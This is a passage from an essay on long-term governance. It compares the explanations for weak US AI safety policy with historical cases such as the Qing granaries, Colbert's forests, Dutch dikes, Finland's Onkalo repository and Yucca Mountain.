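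Respondents gave up nothing by giving these answers, like those who supported disaster prevention in Gilens and colleagues' survey. People might answer differently if the question mentioned a lost job or a Chinese lead in AI. They also rarely vote on AI alone, so a politician could ignore the majority view and still win. But if most voters would accept slower progress, their impatience cannot explain the lack of a speed limit.

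The September accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The approaching election may have encouraged the White House to take visible action on safety. The audits would come later, so voters could not yet judge whether they worked.

### Short terms of office or other causes?

If short terms of office were the main obstacle, officials would still act on dangers that might arrive before they left. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Amodei's warning concerned 2027. Even an official who cared only about their own time in office would have to weigh that danger in full if they believed the warning. Short terms may matter more for slower dangers, such as the catastrophe Hubinger considers possible within a decade, because most of that decade falls after the current term.

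The governors of California, New York and Illinois serve four-year terms, just like the president, yet all three signed laws that create binding duties while the White House relied on promises. Term length cannot explain that difference. Party may explain some of it, since Democrats governed all three states. State officials also have less reason to worry about who leads the world in AI. Electoral pressure cannot explain China's record either, because its leaders do not face competitive elections, yet developers there published almost no safety reports for years.

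Rivalry with China is the explanation that best matches what federal officials themselves say. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". On that view, leading in AI matters so much that even a patient government would reject almost any slowdown. Officials also have political reasons to say this, because a policy is easier to defend in public as a response to a foreign threat than as a favour to donors.

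Doubt about the danger probably matters too. Trump has said that the race will have a winner and a loser, and Mills counts him among those who expect AI to turn out safe. People who see little danger can reject a slowdown because of its drawbacks without being short-sighted. The change of approach after Mythos supports this explanation, since the same officials, with the same terms of office and the same rival, began testing models once they saw what one could do.

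Lobbying may have influenced the details of AI policy more than its direction. Companies spent money to oppose some audits, then agreed to audits in an accord they could leave at any time. The effect of lobbying is hard to measure because an administration that already wanted fast progress might have made the same choices without any donations. There is also no comparison country that has frontier AI companies but no lobbying and no foreign rival.

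## Planning across generations in different states and eras

AI policy is too young to show whether a safety plan will outlive the people who made it, but some older projects have lasted for centuries. The important facts about each project are who paid for it, who benefited and how soon, what kept later rulers from dropping it, and how long it lasted. The people who started these projects usually had urgent reasons of their own, such as a shortage of ship timber or a recent flood, so the benefit to later generations is weak evidence that anyone started a project for their sake.

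### China's public granaries

From about 1680, the emperors of the Qing dynasty built up public granaries across China. Officials bought grain when it was plentiful, then sold it cheaply, lent it or gave it away when food ran short. The historian Wong shows in *Chinese Traditions of Grain Storage* that recorded stocks reached about 30 million shi (a shi is about 100 litres) by the mid-eighteenth century and over 45 million in the 1790s, though the true peak was probably lower. China had roughly 300 million people by then, so even the recorded peak was less than two weeks' food per person. The granaries could still prevent a famine because harvests seldom failed everywhere at once and officials could move grain between provinces.

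Much of the early funding came from people who wanted status. An edict of 1681 let them obtain an academic title by donating grain. This worked well in some provinces but hardly at all in others, such as Shaanxi, which averaged less than 40 shi a year over two decades. Several provinces also added a surtax on farmland, and provincial treasuries later paid a larger share. Guangxi province raised 1.3 million taels of silver to buy grain for its granaries but spent more than three-quarters of it on other things.

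The benefits came within a few years, and the rulers shared in them. Wong describes grain storage as "a practical matter of political self-interest", and an ancient text that officials knew well warned that hungry people would scorn a prince's orders. Wang, Miao and He (2015), in *Did Civilian Granaries Affect Social Stability?*, found less unrest between 1817 and 1856 where granaries held more grain. Peace may also have made it easier to keep granaries full.

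The system depended on emperors who checked the accounts and on officials who knew that a food crisis could harm their careers. It had no independent fund to protect it from later rulers. By the 1780s, when a court favourite named Heshen dominated appointments, connections probably mattered more than performance. Officials had also grown tired of a job that never went perfectly and often brought accusations of corruption.

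The accounts showed only part of the decline. Average recorded stocks fell only from 36 million shi in 1740–1795 to 31 million in 1812–1856, but their year-to-year variation, a rough measure of how much grain officials were handing out and replacing, fell by more than half. In Hubei province, real stocks in 1814 were less than a quarter of the official target.

To protect the grain reserves, the government in 1799 restricted handouts to years of natural disaster, which gave officials fewer chances to steal. As a result, grain rotted in storage in at least two provinces.

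Help from the capital may also have weakened local effort. Shiue (2004), in *Local Granaries and Central Government Disaster Relief*, found that provinces that more often received central relief stored less grain. Their officials had less reason to pay for reserves if the central government would help in a shortage.

Huge rebellions after 1850 finished off the system, which had lasted about 170 years, as armies took its grain and money. When drought struck five northern provinces in 1876, 9.5 to 13 million people died, according to *North China famine, 1876-79*. A century earlier, the state had several times prevented a serious drought from causing mass starvation. By the 1870s, military rivalry had displaced this safety programme. The state's treasury was depleted, and powerful officials wanted to spend what remained on coastal defence or on recovering territory in the north-west.

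### Forests in France and Japan

An oak can take more than a century to grow large enough for a warship, so a king who plants one will not live to use the timber. In 1669 Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, nevertheless introduced strict rules for felling and regrowing France's forests. He had warned the king that the loss of timber threatened warship construction, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Colbert's “L’ordonnance des eaux et forêts”*.

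The Crown's yearly income from forests rose from 228,000 livres in 1661 to 1,028,000 in 1683, according to Charlois' *350th anniversary of the Water and Forest decree of Louis XIV* (2019), so it didn't have to wait a century for a return. Villagers bore much of the burden, because the state tried to stop them from using the woods as they always had. They resisted for generations, and the Solutions Journal reports killings of forest guards in several parts of France in 1843 alone.

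The rules outlasted Colbert and the monarchy he served, and parts remained in force until 1827. How well they worked is less clear. By the 1780s, officials were warning that much of the country's forest was in ruins, though modern historians think they exaggerated, according to History Today's *Saving the Forests of Revolutionary France*. The navy was often short of money because Louis XIV and his successor prioritized land wars.

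A long plan can also fail because the need it was meant to meet disappears, and even a perfectly patient planner has to allow for that chance. Futility Closet's *Plain Sailing* (2017) tells the popular story that Colbert had the forest of Tronçais in central France planted to supply the navy two centuries later. When the oaks matured, navies were changing to steam and iron. The historian Fernand Braudel remarked that "Colbert had thought of everything except the steamship." Winemakers now prize the wood for barrels, but nobody in 1670 could have justified the expense that way.

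Japan's rulers faced a timber shortage at about the same time. According to Marten, a growing population, wars and then the building of new cities had stripped many hillsides. Totman argues in *The Green Archipelago* that the country was heading for ecological disaster until the late 1600s, when people began to regrow forests systematically. The shogun's government and the regional lords restricted logging and promoted planting, partly because forest damage was making natural disasters worse, according to METI's *Learn what just enough is*. The lords of Owari, a domain in central Japan, threatened to behead one person for every protected tree felled.

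Benefits for villagers, as well as punishment, helped keep the trees standing. *The Role of Villagers in Domain and State Forest Management* (Aoki, 2019) explains that villagers could still meet their basic needs from many of the lords' forests. Some lords also gave villagers who planted trees a share of the timber. This gave the people best placed to ruin a forest a reason to look after it, which French villagers often lacked. But Japan also fought no major foreign wars for over two centuries, and its population grew little after about 1720. These conditions may have saved as many trees as the villagers' share did.

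In parts of China, investors bought shares in forests that would take two or three decades to mature. They could sell the shares before the harvest, so, like a London leaseholder who expects to move house, they could profit from a distant benefit without waiting for it.

### Dutch flood defence since 1953

The storm that led to the Thames Barrier killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands on the night of 31 January 1953 and in the following days. Engineers had warned since the 1930s that the dikes in the south-west were too low, but the country had been repairing war damage and had other claims on its budget. Within three weeks of the flood, the government appointed a committee to plan new defences.

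David van Dantzig, a mathematician who advised the committee, treated the height of a dike as an investment. Let p be the yearly chance of a flood at the present height, V the damage a flood would do, δ the yearly discount rate and k the cost of each extra metre. If raising the dike by X metres reduces the chance of a flood to p × e^(−αX), the best height is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

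kX + p × V × e^(−αX) / δ

The first part is the cost of building, and the second is the present value of all future flood damage. One more centimetre stops being worthwhile when the yearly chance of a flood has fallen to

δk / (αV)

A country that discounts at 7 percent instead of 2 percent should therefore accept floods 3.5 times as often. But the difference in height is small. Van Dantzig took α to be about 2.6, which means that each extra metre makes a flood about 13 times rarer. The less patient country would then build its dikes only about half a metre lower:

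ln(3.5) / 2.6 ≈ 0.48 metres

Ordinary impatience could explain slightly low dikes, but not years of inaction on dikes that engineers considered dangerous.

The Dutch parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and national taxpayers paid for most of the dams and barriers that followed. People behind each new dam were safer as soon as it closed, long before the last major barrier opened in 1997. Fishermen and environmental groups objected to the planned solid dam across the Eastern Scheldt, a large sea inlet, because it would have destroyed the salt-water habitat, so parliament agreed instead to a barrier with gates that close only in storms. The barrier opened in 1986, later and at a much higher price, but the project kept its public support.

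The committee proposed that the defences of the most populated area should withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Parliament wrote such standards into law in 1996 and replaced them in 2017. Under the present law, by 2050 nobody living behind the main dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Stretches of dike that protect more people or more valuable property have stricter standards. A future minister can still let a dike decay, but regular inspections would show that it no longer met the legal standard.

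Since 2012 the government has also had to present a Delta Programme to parliament every year, prepared by a commissioner responsible for keeping the work on course. The Delta Fund provides more than €1 billion a year, with spending planned well over a decade ahead. These arrangements make neglect more visible, but parliament can still cut the fund.

The Netherlands also funds flood protection through 21 local water boards, some with medieval origins, which hold elections and collect their own taxes. The boards pay about half the cost of the national programme to strengthen dikes, so many of the people who fund the programme live behind those dikes.

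The Delta Programme is the best example here of a government that acted before a disaster, though recent scares helped prompt it. High rivers forced about 250,000 Dutch people to leave their homes in 1995, and Hurricane Katrina struck two years before the government appointed the commission that proposed the programme. The programme's hardest years may be ahead, since the country has to strengthen roughly 2,000 kilometres of dikes by 2050.

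### Nuclear waste in Finland and the United States

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so most of the people a permanent store protects have not been born yet. Ordinary discounting gives them almost no weight. At 2 percent a year, €1 billion of damage in 1,000 years has a present value of about €2.50. A government that relied only on that calculation would leave the fuel in temporary stores for as long as they were cheap and safe.

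In 1983, Finland set a timetable for disposing of its spent nuclear fuel, with a site to be chosen by 2000 and disposal to begin around 2020. The reactors' owners, TVO and Fortum, have to pay for this, and they contribute to a state fund while the reactors are earning money. They also jointly own Posiva, the company that built the Onkalo repository. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) confirms that they remain responsible for Posiva's finances.

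A Finnish municipality can veto a nuclear facility on its land. Eurajoki already had two reactors, which brought jobs and property taxes. In 1999 Posiva, the company planning a repository there for spent nuclear fuel, agreed to rent an old manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for the elderly. The council accepted the repository by 20 votes to 7 the following year, and parliament then approved it by 159 to 3.

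The companies also benefited early. Under Finnish law, a company needs a credible plan for a reactor's waste to get permission to run it, and parliament approved a fifth reactor a year after it approved the repository. Concern for descendants may still have mattered a great deal, but the project did not depend on it alone.

On 22 October 2026, Finland's government granted Onkalo the world's first operating licence for a permanent store of spent nuclear fuel, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Its operator, Posiva, cannot start until the nuclear regulator completes a final inspection, and it has not announced a start date. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), workers are expected to bury about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year,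 and close the tunnels in the 2120s, after which responsibility will pass to the state. Posiva must also update its case for the store's long-term safety within ten years and keep records that the state can use after the closure.

Posiva applied for the licence in 2021 and hoped to start in 2024. The regulator did not approve the plan until August 2026, partly because Posiva's documents had gaps and partly because of uncertainties about long-term safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. Waiting cost Posiva money, but no rival could gain an advantage by burying its own waste first.

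The United States began with similar tools. A 1982 law charged nuclear power companies a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which they passed on to their customers, and put the money in a dedicated fund. In return, the federal government promised to start taking their waste by 31 January 1998. Officials were to compare several sites and eventually build two repositories, so that no single region would bear the whole burden.

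In 1987 Congress stopped the comparison of candidate sites for a nuclear waste repository and told officials to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a thinly populated state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode him. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had fought the project for two decades, was Senate majority leader. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped paying for the licensing process in 2011.

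In 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff concluded that the design met most of the technical requirements, but that the government did not control the land and water rights it needed. The site still has no licence and holds no waste. More than 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain at power plants and other temporary stores. The government has paid the power companies over $10 billion in damages for missing its deadline.

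The U.S. nuclear waste fund holds more than $40 billion, so money was not the obstacle. But Congress has to vote each year before anyone can spend it, so the fund did not protect the project from politics. Short terms of office do not explain the difference between Finland and the United States, because Finnish parliaments and American presidents both serve four years.

Local consent is a better explanation. Since 1999 the United States has buried waste from nuclear weapons work in a salt bed in New Mexico, near a town whose leaders wanted the jobs. The site reopened after an accident closed it for nearly three years. Consent was probably not the only factor at Yucca Mountain, where scientists also disagreed about how quickly water might carry waste through the rock. Finland also had much less waste to bury.

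### Do secure autocrats plan further ahead?

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to keep power has a reason to invest, because he can tax the results later, while one who expects to fall soon has a reason to seize whatever he can. On this view, a secure autocrat has reason to plan further ahead than a president, especially if he hopes to pass power to his children.

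The Qing granaries give the claim some support. The system grew for most of the roughly 135 years that three emperors ruled, but it began to decline in the 1780s. By then the third, the Qianlong emperor, had been on the throne for over forty years and faced no election or serious rival, yet his security did not keep officials honest or interested in the granaries.

Autocracies also handle changes of leader badly, and a programme that depends on one man's will is unlikely to outlast him. The disputed succession of an infant emperor in 1875 left the Chinese court weak and divided a year before the great drought began. In 1948 Stalin launched a plan to plant more than 5 million hectares of trees by 1965 to protect Soviet farmland from drought. His successors abandoned it soon after he died in 1953, and many of the young trees did not survive.

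Secure rulers can make terrible mistakes that nobody dares to report. China's government faced no electoral pressure to think short-term, yet about 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–1962 that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines of this kind do not occur in working democracies with a free press, because governments there have to answer for them. His argument fits famines better than slower dangers, which may cause no visible harm for journalists to report until it is too late.

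Comparisons of many countries do not favour autocracies either. Democracies pass more climate laws on average, according to a study that Ogami reviews, and Hauser and colleagues found a positive correlation between democracy and sustainable energy policy. Neither measure shows how much harm the policies prevent, since a democracy may pass several weak laws where an autocracy issues one effective order.

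Democracies in which parties share power may find it easier to keep a plan going. A party that expects to sit in a later coalition has less reason to fear that its opponents will undo its work. Coalitions usually govern the Netherlands and Finland, while control of the US government alternates between two parties. This explanation is plausible, but so few countries can't establish it.

### When elected governments impose early costs

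Pensions are a good test of whether democracies will accept costs now for benefits later. A government can raise contributions now and build up a fund, or keep contributions low and leave future workers to pay more. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Alan Jacobs compared such choices in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States over more than a century. He found that safety from electoral defeat led governments to accept early costs only when two other conditions also held.

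Leaders had to believe that the sacrifice would produce a larger benefit later. They also needed enough control over the decision to stop the groups that would bear the sacrifice from blocking it or shifting it onto others.

Canada's 1997 pension reform met all three conditions. Contributions rose from 5.6 percent of covered pay in 1996 to 9.9 percent in 2003, and a new board invested the money at arm's length from ministers. The governing Liberals faced an opposition split among several parties. Federal and provincial governments had to agree on the change, so opponents could not easily blame either level of government alone.

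The American experience shows why it matters whether people believe a future benefit will arrive. Franklin Roosevelt's original Social Security plan of 1935 would have built up a large reserve from early contributions. Critics doubted that the government would hold so much money without spending it, and in 1939 Congress postponed a tax increase and started paying benefits sooner. Seventy years later, Americans in Jacobs and Matthews's survey expressed much the same doubt about politicians.

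In 1983, with US Social Security months from running out of money, leaders of both parties backed tax increases and a higher retirement age. Sharing the blame protected them much as a safe majority would have. The rise in the retirement age began almost two decades later and takes full effect only in 2027, so most of the politicians who voted for it would never have to answer to the 66-year-olds who had to keep working.

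Ogami cites case studies in which electoral safety also helped governments strengthen climate policy, and research linking weaker electoral competition to higher petrol taxes in rich democracies. Electoral safety allows a government to make sacrifices for the future, but a government with a large majority and no interest in the future can also neglect it without fear of losing office.

Another study in Ogami's review found that when rich countries cut spending, the share that goes to infrastructure and research tends to fall, while education and childcare hold up better. Voters notice right away when a nursery closes, just as they notice disaster relief.

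Jacobs chose cases that let him follow politicians' reasoning closely, so they are not a random sample of long-term decisions. Pensions also have advantages that many safety programmes lack. Actuaries can forecast the number of pensioners decades ahead, and most workers who pay extra expect to collect something themselves.

### Offices that speak for the future

Some parliaments have tried to give later generations a voice directly. The four best-known offices have very different powers.

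| Office | Main powers | Resources | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | A small staff within parliament | No new commissioner after 2006, law repealed in 2010 |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations, 2008 | Investigate complaints and intervene in court cases | About 35 staff | Reduced in 2012 to a deputy in the general ombudsman's office |
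| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Study long-term questions and answer a government report once each term | 17 members of parliament and a few officials | Permanent since 2000 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, created by a 2015 Act | Review public bodies and make recommendations they may reject with reasons | About £1.5 million a year in its early years | Still operating |

Israel's commission had the most useful power. When a bill was close to a deadline, the commission could threaten to delay it by asking for more time to prepare an opinion. Members of parliament complained about the commission's cost and interference, and did not appoint a successor to the first commissioner. Much of what is known about its influence comes from people who worked there, so its real effect is hard to judge.

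Hungary's office had a clearer success, even after its powers shrank. The deputy ombudsman objected to a law that would have threatened the country's groundwater by letting people drill wells without a permit. The president referred the law to the Constitutional Court, which struck it down in 2018. The court might have reached the same decision without the objection.

Supporters of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act often cite the 2019 cancellation of a planned motorway around Newport. The future generations commissioner had opposed the road, and the first minister gave its environmental damage more weight than the planning inspector had. But he also said that Wales could not afford it, which would have been enough to stop it. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, because she considered its duties too general to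 enforce that way.

The Finnish committee has lasted the longest and poses the least threat to ministers. It rarely handles bills and cannot block them, and it is difficult to find a specific decision that it changed. It may still influence politicians who serve on it early in their careers. Several later became ministers, though ambitious politicians might have done so anyway.

*Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2016) describes government units that Britain, Australia and New Zealand set up to think about long-term policy. All three disappeared, and New Zealand's lasted barely a year. A New Zealand unit that dealt with the prime minister's daily problems survived. Ministers found the long-term advisers irrelevant when they reported on distant problems and unwelcome when they challenged current policy.

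In this small sample, offices that can obstruct a government tend to lose their powers, while those that can only advise tend to survive but have little effect. The Dutch Delta Commissioner has an easier position, with a specific job, a budget and legal standards that parliament has already accepted. The commissioner therefore does not have to persuade each new minister that the future matters.

### Features of plans that lasted and plans that failed

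Studying only the plans that lasted can easily mislead, because failures leave fewer traces. Suppose 100 governments create a dedicated fund for a long-term project and 100 do not, and ten projects survive in each group. The fund made no difference, but a historian who studies only the 20 survivors will find that half of them had one and might credit it for their survival.

Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* fairly presents Iceland's parliament, founded in 930, and a Japanese temple-building firm that lasted over 1,400 years as rare examples of institutions that endure, but these examples cannot show what makes an institution endure. The report also lists the creation of new government bodies for the future among recent successes. By that standard, Israel's commission counted as a success when it was created in 2001, regardless of how long it would last.

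Yucca Mountain is useful because it failed and left thorough records.

| Feature | Qing granaries | Dutch flood defence | Onkalo | Yucca Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early benefit to those who could block it | Order and career rewards for officials | Safety behind each new dam | Local income and permission to run reactors | Little for Nevada |
| Dedicated money | No lasting fund | Delta Fund and local taxes | Fund paid for by reactor owners | Fund of over $40 billion |
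| Official targets | Quotas, often missed | Legal flood standards | Government timetable | Legal deadline, missed |
| Consent from the places affected | Varied | Elected water boards | Municipal veto | State veto overridden |

Laws, funds and expert agencies were present in the failure as well as the successes, so they are not enough. The clearest difference is that the Dutch and Finnish projects gave early benefits to people who could have stopped them. The French forests fit this pattern, since the Crown gained quickly and the villagers who gained nothing fought the rules for generations. The granaries fit it too, since officials maintained them until doing so no longer helped their careers.

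Repeated checking also distinguishes the projects that lasted from Yucca Mountain. Dutch engineers inspect the dikes against a published standard, and Finnish regulators will review Onkalo's safety for decades. The Qing state inspected its granaries too, but in its later years the accounts listed grain that was not there. Checking seems to help only if someone acts on the problems it finds.

A durable plan can be dangerous when it is wrong. From 1935 the US Forest Service tried to put out every wildfire by ten o'clock the next morning. It did this for decades, which let dead wood and dense undergrowth build up in many western forests and made later fires worse. China's one-child policy lasted 35 years. Officials justified it as a way to protect the country's future prosperity and enforced it with compulsory abortions and sterilisations. It left fewer young workers to support a growing number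 of old people. Both policies needed a way for the people they harmed to change the plan without ending it, as the Dutch allowed at the Eastern Scheldt.
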